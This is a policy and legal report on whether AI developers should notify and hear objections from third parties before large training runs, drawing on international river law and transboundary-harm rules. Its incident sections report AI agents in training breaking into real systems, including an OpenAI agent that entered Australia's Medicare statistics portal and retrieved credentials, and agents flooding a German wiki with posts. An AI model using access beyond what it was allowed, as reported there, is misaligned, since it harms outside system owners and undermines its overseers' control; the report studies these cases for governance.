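# Notice and objection procedures for large AI training runs that affect third parties

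## What is a notice and objection procedure, and whom could a training run affect?

A notice and objection procedure is a set of rules that applies when one party plans an activity that may harm others. The planner must tell them beforehand, hear their objections, and hold off for a time while the two sides talk. If they cannot agree, an outside body looks into the dispute. Town planning works roughly like this in many countries. Someone who wants to build a tower applies for permission, the council writes to the neighbours, and the neighbours get a few weeks to respond. States that share rivers have a fuller version, backed by treaties and courts.

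In this report, a third party is anyone other than the developer and its customers whom the training or release of a large AI model may affect. Third parties include people who live next to the data centre, people whose writing goes into the training data and, as several governments learned in 2026, the owners of websites that AI systems break into during training. The question is whether a developer should have to warn them, listen to them, wait and, as a last resort, accept someone else's decision.

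### The four steps

For AI, the procedure would apply to a training run, the computation that produces a model from data. A company plans the run in advance, and it lasts weeks or months. The procedure begins with notice, which is information about the planned run, sent before the run starts to those it may affect.

Those who receive the notice may reply with a documented objection, which states its reasons and evidence. Nobody can answer or check an objection that gives no reasons, but a hydrologist can confirm or refute a claim that the new site would draw down a particular aquifer.

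The standstill comes next, a fixed period during which the developer may not go ahead. Without it, an objection could easily come too late, since even a successful objection has no effect once the developer has put the model on the public internet for anyone to copy. The two sides normally spend the standstill in consultation, which requires them to discuss the objection in good faith but not to agree.

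If they still disagree, the dispute escalates to either fact-finding or adjudication. In fact-finding, an impartial body investigates the disputed facts and reports its findings, which the parties need not accept. In adjudication, a court, tribunal or regulator makes a binding decision.

### Being told, being heard and being able to refuse

Much of the confusion about these procedures is about how much power they give the objector. A right to be told gives its holder information and a chance to prepare. For example, a hospital that is warned could check its backup power. A right to be heard also requires the developer or an official to consider the objection and give a reasoned answer before the training run starts, though the developer may then go ahead anyway. A right to refuse lets its holder veto the run, as a patient can refuse surgery.

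A notice and objection procedure gives people the right to be told about a training run and to have their objections heard, but not to veto it. Only the tribunal can stop a run permanently, based on the evidence. The standstill could still act as a veto in practice. A developer that has rented tens of thousands of chips pays for them even when they are idle, so if every new objection restarted the standstill, a determined opponent could delay a run until the developer abandoned it, without ever winning a point. People who fear this are right to examine how long the standstill lasts and how often it can recur, but their concern is not an argument against notifying people or hearing their objections.

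Who receives the notice also matters. Notifying a regulator is easier because it is a single recipient that can keep trade secrets and has staff who can read a technical file. AI disclosure laws tend to favor this approach. But a regulator lacks local knowledge, such as what a farmer knows about nearby wells, and it answers to one government, while the people at risk may live under several others. A developer can also meet every duty to its regulator without informing the people affected.

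### How a large model is made

Work on a large model starts long before any training. The developer decides how big a model it wants, runs small experiments to predict how the big one will turn out, and buys or rents computing power, which can mean signing contracts for chips, buildings and electricity a year or more ahead. By then it knows roughly how much computation the run will take. A common rule of thumb is

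training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, tokens are the word fragments it trains on, and the answer comes out in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is what makes a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, workable as a trigger for prior notice. The developer can tell before it starts whether it will cross the line.

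Pretraining is the long, expensive computation in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, across an enormous body of writing, code and often images, while software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Later training turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. Developers show the model good answers, set it huge numbers of tasks, some of which involve the live internet, and reward successful attempts.

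The developer tests the model and uses it internally, sometimes for months, and some models are never released. To release a model, the developer either sells access, which it can later cut off, or publishes the parameters for anyone to download, which cannot be undone.

These stages overlap, and many products can be built from one pretrained model, so a harm cannot always be traced to a single run. Models can also now affect outsiders before release, so a rule that begins at release is wrong to treat training as a private computation until then. Axios, in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, had both disclosed within a month that their models had hacked into real organisations during standard safety tests before release.

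### Who could be affected

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) adopts Louis W. Pauly's way of sorting risks by their complexity and the time it takes to respond to them. The range runs from harms with identifiable victims, a known location and a loss that an insurer can quantify to slow, diffuse and systemic harms such as environmental degradation. Tran writes about compensation after the event. A procedure that runs before the event has slightly different requirements. The developer must be able to find a third party in time to notify it, and that party must be able to connect the harm it fears to a particular training run rather than to AI in general.

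| Affected party | How harm arrives | Can the developer identify the party beforehand? | Could anyone trace the harm to one run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of the data centre | Demand for power and water, noise, polluted air | Yes, by address | To the site, yes; to one run, seldom |
| People whose data or works go into training | Copying, loss of privacy, lost income | In part: the developer has the data but often no names or contacts | The copying, if records exist; the lost income, hardly |
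| Owners of systems that an agent intrudes on | Unauthorised access, altered files, cost of cleaning up | Only as a type of organisation | Usually, from the developer's own logs |
| Other states | Intrusions on public bodies; attacks and accidents that cross borders | Every state is a candidate | An intrusion, yes; wider effects, rarely |
| The public at large | Misuse, lost work, large accidents | Everyone, so nobody in particular | Rarely |

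Neighbours are the easy case for notice, but they usually object to the building and its power supply. Because these will serve many runs and a great deal of ordinary customer traffic, it is most useful to tell neighbours before any particular run is scheduled.

People whose works are used in training are hard to notify. A developer that copies a large part of the web knows broadly what it copied but has no way to write to each author. A novelist may be able to show that a dataset contained her book, but it is far harder to show that one model, among several trained on the same book, reduced her sales.

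A training run can affect the owners of systems that its models intrude on. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of such owners by 25 September 2026. They included governments, universities and public agencies, partly because research tasks tend to send models to authoritative sources. Other victims would have been much harder to list in advance. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Such harm is comparatively easy to trace, but the developer holds the logs, and the owner may notice nothing until the developer writes to them.

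States in effect appear in the table twice, because a state owns systems that an agent can enter and also represents everyone inside its borders, including people who will never learn which model harmed them. A foreign state has no say over the regulator in the developer's home country.

The public at large is the hardest class to identify in advance, and catastrophic risk is only part of the reason. Tran recounts the case of an Australian regional mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. No notice could have singled him out before the system produced his name. The link between developer and victim is even harder to trace when other companies stand between them. In another of Tran's examples, a South-East Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an open American model and the chatbot gives bad advice. The firm's liability is fairly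 clear, but that of the company that trained the model is unsettled.

### The Medicare portal breach

One intrusion is unusually well documented. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, and that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. The model went beyond those statistics.

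Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in the Australian parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had documented the episode by 12 August, during a review of past activity. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. In all, 83 days passed between the intrusion and the first message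 to anyone in government, and OpenAI knew about the intrusion for the last 29 of them. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the formal notification.

The government announced the breach on 24 September, describing it as small in effect but serious in principle. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, report that Marles said the portal held aggregated data on healthcare use and no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and the choice of a public mailbox. OpenAI attributed the time between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to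 ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. On 28 September, the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better.

OpenAI's first email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning login details, but the statement of 28 September, as relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Marles describing the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites as "entirely normal". OpenAI later reported failed attempts to get past access controls at one of those sites and, at another, a query for information that may not have been public. Neither OpenAI nor the government was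 necessarily lying. Impartial fact-finding is meant for cases like this, where at first the only evidence of what the model did came from OpenAI, and the government reassured the public before that evidence was complete.

It is hard to say how much a prior notice would have helped. Nobody at OpenAI could have named Services Australia in advance. The company's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", where "runs" evidently means single attempts at a task, and a separate notice for each would be absurd. But OpenAI knew what kind of website its research questions led to and that this model lacked the usual safeguards. It could have told national cyber security agencies both facts in one notice for the whole programme and given them a number to call. An agency might have objected that such a model should work from stored copies of public sites. A developer can grant a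 request that specific, or refuse it with reasons. It is unclear whether the government would have acted on a warning of a possible breach, since it took nine days to pass news of a real one to the prime minister's office.

Australia's response has focused on faster notice after an incident. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One of them, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". OpenAI and Anthropic had already told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. With such a duty, the email would have come sooner, but Services Australia would still have had no chance to object before the model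 went online.

The government also plans a regulator with powers to evaluate models and impose penalties, and it is considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing the laws that already criminalise breaking into computers. Nobody has tested whether those laws apply. According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law, but the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not investigated because no one had formally reported a crime.

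## How do states that share a river notify each other and object?

A state that dams a river changes the water supply of everyone downstream, including people in other countries. France and Spain agreed in 1866 that each would give notice before altering a stream that ran into the other's territory. Treaties for the Drava in 1954 and the Senegal in 1972 contain a similar duty, according to the commentary on *Article 12* of the UN Watercourses Convention. That convention, formally the *Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), contains the fullest general version of the procedure. It came into force in August 2014 and binds only the states that have joined it.

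The Convention is based on equitable and reasonable use. Each state may use the part of the river in its territory, but it must take the interests of the other river states into account. No use has automatic priority, although vital human needs get special regard. A separate article obliges each state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to the others. If significant harm still occurs, the state that caused it must work with the affected state to reduce it and, where appropriate, discuss compensation. Just Security's *Himalayan Water Disputes Awaken the Tensions and Promises of the UN Watercourses* recounts that some scholars see a contradiction here, since equitable use permits a state to develop the river while the duty to prevent harm exposes it to liability for doing so.

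In the 1920s, New York City planned to take water from the upper Delaware River, and New Jersey, downstream, sued. The US Supreme Court let New York go ahead, but capped the diversion at an amount that would not substantially injure recreation on the river or the oyster fisheries in Delaware Bay. It also made New York treat its sewage and release water from its reservoirs to keep up a minimum flow. McCaffrey (1987) describes the case in *Third report on the law of the non-navigational uses of international watercourses*, written for the UN lawyers who drafted the Convention.

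New York could hardly have worked out those limits alone, because the people who knew what the oysters needed lived downstream. A state cannot tell whether its share of a river is fair until it hears from the other states that share it. McCaffrey called procedural rules an "indispensable adjunct" to equitable use.

### From notice to fact-finding

A state that plans a dam, a canal or a factory must first judge whether the plan may have a significant adverse effect on another river state. If it may, Article 12 requires the planning state to notify the other state before carrying out the plan or permitting anyone else to. The government must therefore give notice of private companies' projects too. The notice must include the available technical data and the results of any environmental impact assessment.

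The notified state then has six months to study the plan (Article 13). If the evaluation poses special difficulty, the planning state must grant six more months on request. During this time the planning state must supply any further data that it has and the other needs. Article 14 also bars it from starting work without the notified state's consent, but only until the reply period ends.

A state that considers the plan inequitable or too harmful must attach a documented explanation of its reasons to its reply (Article 15). If it does not reply, the planning state may go ahead with the project as notified, though the duties of equitable use and harm prevention still apply (Article 16). Failing to reply can also reduce any compensation the state later claims, which gives it a good reason to object on time. If a downstream state ignores the notice and claims compensation once a dam is built,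 the upstream state can deduct what it spent after the deadline on work it would not have done had it received an objection in time.

After an objection, the two states must consult and, if necessary, negotiate, each giving reasonable regard to the other's rights and legitimate interests (Article 17). The objecting state can have the work delayed for another six months, but only if it asks when it sends the objection.

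If no notice comes, a state with reasonable grounds to expect significant harm may demand it, again with documented reasons (Article 18). The planning state can refuse, but it must explain why in writing, and the other state can then insist on talks and a six-month pause. This prevents a government from deciding alone that its project is harmless. The procedure depends on the neighbour finding out about the project, which is fairly easy with a dam because satellites can photograph the site, but a training run produces much less visible evidence.

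The rules make exceptions for urgency and secrecy. A state may start work at once if public health, public safety or an equally important interest makes the work extremely urgent, but it must formally declare the urgency, send the data and, if asked, negotiate while the work continues (Article 19). It may also withhold data vital to its defence or security, but must still provide as much as it can in good faith (Article 31). No outsider checks either claim in advance.

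If the dispute is still unresolved six months after one side asked for negotiations, Article 33 lets either state demand impartial fact-finding, unless the two have agreed otherwise. Each state nominates one member of a commission, and those members choose a chair who is a national of neither. A state cannot block the inquiry by refusing to nominate anyone, because after three months the other can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a single outsider to act as the commission. The states must give the commission the information it requires and let it inspect the site. They must consider its recommendations in good faith but do not have to follow them.

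### A dam notified on 1 January 2027

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 an upstream state gives notice of a dam, and the downstream state uses all the time it has. Talks start as soon as it objects, and they fail.

| Date | What happens | May the upstream state build? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Notice arrives with the technical data | Only with the downstream state's consent |
| 1 July 2027 | The first six months end; the downstream state has asked for an extension | Only with consent |
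| 1 January 2028 | The extension ends; the downstream state objects, asks for negotiations and requests a pause | No, for six months |
| 1 July 2028 | The pause ends without agreement; either state may now demand fact-finding | Yes, at its own risk |
| 1 October 2028 | If a state demanded fact-finding on 1 July and the nominees still have no chair, either state may turn to the Secretary-General | Yes, at its own risk |

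The pauses add up to 18 months, or 12 if the evaluation poses no special difficulty. The total is shorter if the downstream state replies early. If it objects on 1 March 2027 and requests the pause, the upstream state can build from 1 September. A government that mainly wants delay therefore has reason to reply on the last permitted day. Article 15 tells it to reply as early as possible, but there is no penalty for waiting. These articles don't let an objector restart the clock by raising a second complaint about the same plan, though a substantially different dam would presumably need a fresh notice.

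Fact-finding becomes available only on the day the pause ends. The Convention sets no deadline for the commission's report, and building may continue while the commission works. A downstream state would do better to ask for negotiations earlier. If it did so on 1 July 2027, and a dispute already existed by then, it could demand fact-finding from 1 January 2028, with six months of the pause left.

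### Lake Lanoux: a duty to consult, but no veto

The principle that a neighbour can delay a project but not forbid it is older than the Convention, and its classic statement is the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957). Lake Lanoux lies in the French Pyrenees and drains into the River Carol, which runs through France for about 25 kilometres and then crosses into Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. In 1950 the French electricity company applied to divert the lake's water towards the River Ariège to generate power. France eventually settled on a scheme with a dam to raise the lake's capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and a tunnel to return as much water as was diverted to the Carol before the river reached Spain.

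Spain argued that France could not do this without its prior agreement. The arbitrators reasoned that Spain could then stop a project on French territory, for any reason or none, by withholding its agreement. They called this a "right of veto" and held that they could accept such a severe limit on a state's sovereignty only on clear and convincing evidence. They found none in the 1866 treaty, local custom or the general practice of states.

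They also reasoned from the text of the 1866 agreement, which required prior notice of works. If the agreement had also required consent, the notice requirement would have been unnecessary, since nobody can ask for consent to a plan without revealing it.

Spain was still entitled to more than notice. The Arbitral Tribunal wrote that "France is entitled to exercise her rights; she cannot ignore Spanish interests." France had to consider every interest that the works might affect, even one that no treaty protected as a right, and show that it had genuinely tried to reconcile Spanish interests with its own. It would have broken this duty by breaking off the talks without justification, delaying abnormally or systematically refusing to consider Spanish proposals. France also could not skip the notice because it thought the works harmless, since the state at risk is the judge of its own interests.

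By that standard France had done enough. In 1953 it had offered to return only as much water as Spanish users needed at the time. In January 1954 it offered to return all the diverted water, and in 1955 it added a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres. In March 1956 it offered to time the flow to the irrigation season and to keep a reserve for dry years. The head of the Spanish delegation replied that it was useless to discuss volumes, because Spain would not accept any diversion.

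I think of these concessions as the best evidence that objections can improve a project even when the objector has no veto.

The evidence has limits because the two governments had discussed the lake on and off since 1917, and a 1929 arbitration treaty meant that France might have to defend its conduct before outsiders. Still, relations survived the award. France and Spain reached an agreement on the lake in July 1958, and the *Exchange of letters constituting an agreement between France and Spain* (1970) shows a joint supervisory commission still proposing changes to it years later.

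Spain also worried that France would one day use its control of the tunnel to cut off the water. The arbitrators answered that the law does not presume bad faith, and that they knew of no rule against a state acquiring the means to injure its neighbour. They reasoned that people could misuse many modern technologies, and that a state did not need permission from everyone it might threaten before owning them. The same reasoning would apply if a government objected to a foreign AI model because of what its owner might do with it.

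### Pulp Mills: a breach without a remedy

*Lake Lanoux* left open what happens to a state that skips the procedure. The International Court of Justice answered that question in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), and the answer is discouraging for objectors.

The two countries had their own treaty for the river, the 1975 Statute, and a joint commission called CARU. A state that planned works on the river had to inform CARU, which had 30 days to make a preliminary decision on whether they might cause significant damage. If CARU decided they might, or could not decide, the planning state had to notify its neighbour through CARU. The neighbour then had 180 days to reply. An objection had to identify the harmful aspects of the plan, give technical reasons and suggest changes. The two states then had another 180 days to negotiate, after which either could go to the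 Court.

Uruguay approved two pulp mills on its bank without going through these steps. CARU asked repeatedly about the Spanish company ENCE's mill and received only a summary written for the public. Uruguay gave that mill its initial environmental authorisation on 9 October 2003, and Argentina received notice of the environmental assessment some weeks later. Botnia's mill got its authorisation in February 2005, and Argentina received the file between August 2005 and January 2006. Uruguay pointed out that the companies themselves had told CARU about the mills, but the judges held that this could not replace notice from the state.

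In May 2005 the governments set up a group of experts to negotiate, but work on the Botnia mill continued. Uruguay described the foundations as preparatory work. The judges disagreed and held that a state may neither build nor authorise building while the procedure is under way. Otherwise, they wrote, "the negotiations between the parties would no longer have any purpose."

The Court also had to decide whether a state may build once negotiations have failed. Argentina argued that the state must wait for the Court's ruling, and that this gave its neighbour no veto because the judges would have the last word. Uruguay replied that a neighbour could then block an essential project for as long as a lawsuit lasted. The Court agreed with Uruguay. The Statute banned building during the procedure but not afterwards, and it gave the judges power to settle disputes about the treaty but not to approve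 factories. Once the negotiation period was over, the planning state could build "at its own risk". The Convention doesn't ban building after its last pause either, so a court would probably read it the same way.

Argentina sued in May 2006 and asked for emergency measures, which the Court refused in July. ENCE's sponsors abandoned their mill that September, as Maljean-Dubois and Richard note. Botnia's mill, one of the largest pulp mills in the world, had been running since November 2007, according to *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne 2010). It had therefore been operating for well over two years when the Court ruled in April 2010.

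In Argentina's case against Uruguay over a mill on their shared river, the International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties. It found by eleven to three that Uruguay had not broken its duties to protect the river, because Argentina had the burden of proof and had not shown that the mill's discharges harmed the water or its wildlife. The Court formally declared that Uruguay had acted unlawfully but refused to have the mill dismantled. Argentina had argued that Uruguay earlier accepted that risk, but the Court reasoned that Uruguay would have been free to build after the talks anyway and that the mill had not been shown to break any environmental rule. The Court also refused compensation for tourism and farming, and it declined to order guarantees that Uruguay would follow the procedure in future because it presumed Uruguay's good faith.

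It would have been strange to demolish a mill that, on the evidence, was not polluting the river. But leaving it in place means that a state can skip the notice, build during the talks and keep what it has built, unless someone can later prove serious harm. The procedure was supposed to let Argentina influence the mill before it was built, and a declaration five years later could not do that. A penalty stronger than a declaration but short of demolition would have helped, as would halting construction in 2006.

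### Who uses the procedure?

The United Nations lists 42 parties to the Convention. Sierra Leone joined in July 2025 and Botswana in January 2026, but China, India, Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia have not joined. Only four parties, Botswana, Hungary, Montenegro and the Netherlands, have declared in advance that they accept binding settlement by a court or arbitrators. For the other parties, compulsory fact-finding is the last stage of a dispute unless both sides agree to go further.

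States outside the Convention still have some duties. Rieu-Clarke, Moynihan and Magsig's *UN Watercourses Convention User's Guide* explains that many rivers have their own treaties, and that the Convention fills gaps where a river has no treaty or its treaty omits some states or subjects. Customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states and binds them without a treaty, covers some of what treaties leave out. In a 2022 case between Chile and Bolivia, neither of which was a party to the Convention, the International Court of Justice treated equitable use and the prevention of significant harm as custom, according to Just Security. McCaffrey argues that notice of planned measures is also custom. It would be much harder to argue that custom includes a six-month deadline.

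China's dam on the Yarlung Tsangpo shows how little notice and objection can achieve. The river flows from Tibet into India and Bangladesh, where it becomes the Brahmaputra. In December 2024 China announced plans to build the world's largest hydroelectric dam there. India protested, citing the environment and the danger that China might withhold water or cause a flood during a conflict, but China began construction in 2025. Just Security reports that India could not point to any river treaty that limited China's actions. The article calls the project an egregious violation of the spirit of the Convention, which seems premature because the dam is not yet holding back water. A failure to consult would be easier to establish, but no agreed timetable applied.

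The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile is a similar case. Ethiopia built and opened it over Egypt's objections, and neither country has joined the Convention. An upstream state has an obvious reason to avoid a treaty that could hold up its dams for 18 months. It is less clear why Egypt and India, which have so much to lose downstream, have also stayed out.

### The World Bank's version

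Some of these states follow a similar procedure when they borrow from the World Bank for irrigation, water supply or hydropower. The Bank has had a policy on shared rivers since 1956. *The World Bank Policy for Projects on International Waterways* (Salman, 2009) traces that policy to Turkey's objection to the Ghab Project in Syria. Iran's objection to an irrigation project in Turkey led to a more detailed version in 1985.

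Under the World Bank's *BP 7.50 Projects on International Waterways*, a state seeking a loan for a project on a shared river must notify the other river states or let the Bank do it. If it refuses both, the Bank stops work on the loan. The other states normally have up to six months to reply. The duty to notify is stronger here than in the Pulp Mills case because the penalty comes before construction and doesn't require a lawsuit.

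Salman describes seven kinds of response to a notice, and outright objection is only one of them. Many states never answer, some because they want neither to approve nor to oppose a neighbour's project. Once the Bank has checked that the notice reached the right ministry, it treats silence as confirmation that the project will not cause appreciable harm. Other states ask for more data and more time, and many reply that they have no objection.

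Some notified states attach conditions or requests to their replies. When Jordan planned to pump water from a shared aquifer to Amman, the other state agreed on condition that nobody drilled wells within a certain distance of the border. Jordan and the Bank accepted because the restriction applied to both sides. For a power project in Nepal, a notified state asked for regular reports on the environmental effects. The Bank declined, pointing to the reports it already publishes. Kenya asked about the combined effect of several projects on Ethiopia's Omo River, which feeds Lake Turkana. The Bank replied that the proposed project's effect was minimal and promised to share the environmental assessment when it was ready.

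When a state formally objects, Bank staff assess its reasons and the likely harm, and consider whether to urge the states to negotiate. Management may also ask independent experts for an opinion. It picks them from a roster of ten, and they cannot be nationals of any state on the river. Management then decides whether to proceed, and can do so despite the objection. A state that writes after the Bank's board has approved the loan gets only a letter of explanation.

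The procedure's weakness is that the Bank judges objections to projects it wants to finance, after telling the objector that the project will do no appreciable harm. Under its rules, a senior manager from outside the regional department joins the decision to make it more objective, but outside experts are optional. Other lenders ask for less. The African Development Bank's 2021 water policy refers to the principles of the Convention and commits the bank to seek broad agreement among river states, but Leb (2023) notes that the policy does not specifically require notification.

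## Does international law require states to warn each other about AI training?

A training run in Texas can affect a country that shares no river or border with the United States. The closest thing to a general rule for such cases is the *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that also drafted the river convention. The articles cover any lawful activity that risks significant harm to another state. The Commission decided against attaching a list of dangerous activities, partly because new technology would soon make it outdated. The articles therefore don't exclude AI at the outset, although the Commission's own examples are activities involving smelters, reservoirs and airport runways.

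### What the 2001 articles require

The government of the country where the activity takes place, which the Commission calls the state of origin, has the first duty. It must require its permission before the activity begins (Article 6) and base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad (Article 7). Major changes to an existing activity need permission too. The International Law Commission's draft commentary on the articles (2001) gives the large-scale use of new technology as an example. A data centre that has long served ordinary customers might therefore need fresh permission before it trains a new kind of model.

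If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the state of origin to send it, with the technical information behind it, to the states likely to be affected. The state of origin must then delay its decision until they reply, for up to six months. This is shorter than under the rules for shared rivers, where an objecting state can extend the pauses to a total of 18 months. Under Article 9, any of the states can request consultations, and they agree on a timetable at the start. If the talks fail, the state of origin may still authorise the activity, as long as it takes the other states' interests into account. The International Law Commission stated explicitly that the affected states have no veto.

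The talks should aim at an "equitable balance of interests", and Article 10 lists the factors to weigh, such as the size of the risk and the value of the activity. Other factors would be more useful to AI negotiators. States must consider whether the developer could get the same result by other means, such as using stored copies of websites, and how far each side is willing to pay for prevention. They must also consider the standards that the affected state applies at home. A government would therefore have a weaker case if it demanded safeguards from foreign developers but not from its own.

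As under the rules for rivers, a state that expects harm but has received no notice can request it. During the talks that follow, it can also ask for a suspension, which the state of origin must arrange "where appropriate" (Article 11). If the states cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can demand fact-finding, under nearly the same rules as for rivers.

The river convention lets a state withhold only data vital to its defence or security, whereas Article 14 also protects industrial secrets and intellectual property. This difference would matter a great deal to AI companies, because a developer could claim that these protections cover almost everything of interest about a training run, including the model's size and training data. Under both texts, the state of origin must still share what it can, but no outsider checks what it withholds.

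### Which AI harms fit the text?

How far the articles reach depends partly on their definition of risk, which includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as "a high probability of causing significant transboundary harm". Harm is significant if it is more than detectable and can be measured by objective standards. The International Law Commission added that risk is what a properly informed observer would see, even if the people running the activity think it is safe. A developer's confidence in its own model therefore does not settle whether training it is risky.

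The second phrase limits the articles to harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences". The Commission gave the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile explodes by accident, but not the risk that its owner uses the weapons in a war, because that harm would result from a decision rather than from the explosives themselves.

Suppose an agent in training breaks into a foreign electricity company's systems and shuts down part of the grid. Hospitals lose power and people die. No person decided to cause this, and a chain of signals and switches connects the data centre to the blackout, so the case fits the text reasonably well. The state of origin could reply that the Commission had in mind things that are dangerous because of what they are made of. If criminals use a released model to attack the same grid, a human decision comes between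 the model and the blackout, and the weapons example counts against including that case.

A model that helps someone make a pathogen raises the same difficulty with far more at stake. A low probability of a disastrous epidemic fits the definition of risk, but the harm occurs only if someone asks the model for help, produces the pathogen and releases it. The Commission wrote of an "intervening policy decision", which sounds more like a government's choice than a terrorist's, so one could argue that the phrase doesn't cover this kind of misuse. Most readers would still say that treating foreseeable misuse as a physical consequence of training extends the text.

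The existing duty to warn does not cover job losses. The Commission chose the word "physical" to exclude harm from monetary and socio-economic policies, and a call centre that closes because a foreign model does its work has suffered no physical harm. A duty to warn other states about job losses would require a new rule.

Loss of control means that a model acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Such a case might fit better than the pathogen, because the harm would be disastrous and no human would have to decide to cause it. But Article 8 applies only if the state of origin's own assessment indicates a risk, and a government that thinks loss of control is fanciful will not find one. A government that did find a risk would have to notify nearly every country in the world.

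The intrusions of 2026 are a poor fit for a rule about significant harm to persons, property or the environment. The Australian Medicare portal held aggregated statistics, and exposing them seems unlikely to have caused such harm.

### The argument from due diligence

Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'* that states already owe each other due diligence over AI. Due diligence requires states to take reasonable care to prevent harm, but not to guarantee that no harm occurs. They base this on two older and broader duties that bind all states under customary international law.

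One argument for a duty to warn comes from the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the channel, in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Coco and Dias take "knowingly" to include what a government should have known. They argue that a government cannot plead ignorance when an AI system fails in a situation it wasn't trained for, because the risk of such failures is well known in the field.

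This duty requires no physical damage, so it suits the Medicare breach better than the 2001 articles do. Breaking into a government's computers arguably violates that state's rights even if nobody is hurt. Australia would still have to show that the US government knew or should have known of the danger. The US could plausibly have denied this in June 2026, but denial became harder that summer after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked real organisations during tests.

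The other duty is the no-harm principle, which the 2001 articles spell out. Coco and Dias argue that it covers more than physical damage. They point out that it grew out of disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and they list lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people as harms that it has covered. These examples are rather weak. The revenue was lost because of where a boundary was drawn, and the anxiety came from a physical danger, so neither would do much to support a claim for lost jobs.

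Timing is the bigger problem for a state that wants to object before a run starts. According to Coco and Dias, a state breaches these duties only after the harm has happened. The earliest safeguard they propose is an impact assessment that begins when the developer conceives the technology, and a state could carry one out without telling anyone.

The Court partly closed that gap in a 2015 judgment on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. It held that if a state's environmental assessment confirms a risk of significant cross-border harm, the state must notify and consult the other state in good faith, where that is necessary to work out how to prevent the harm. A version of Article 8 therefore binds states even without a treaty, at least for environmental harm.

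### The argument from precaution and the right to life

A government can avoid that duty by concluding that there is no risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) proposes a solution. The paper accepts that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI could cause human extinction, and that most of the experts who warn of it do not call it likely. It also cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

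Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life together oblige states to regulate AI development now. Under the precautionary principle, states should not put off preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain, if delay could lead to irreversible harm. Druzin and colleagues regard this as a general principle of international law, which binds states without a treaty, and they argue that it now covers any existential risk to humanity. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.

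The International Law Commission gives them some support. It accepts in its commentary that prevention can involve measures taken out of "abundant caution" to avoid serious or irreversible damage, even without full scientific certainty.

But a government could meet the duty to regulate that Druzin and colleagues describe through strict domestic licensing, without notifying any other state. Notifying people downstream of a planned dam is useful partly because they know things the builder does not. Human extinction would harm every country in the same way, so it is much less obvious what local knowledge a notified state would add, though it might have good scientists or be less inclined to believe the developer. The right to life is also a limited basis for a duty to notify other states, since Coco and Dias describe the duty to protect human rights as one that a state owes to people within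 its own jurisdiction.

### How strong is the case?

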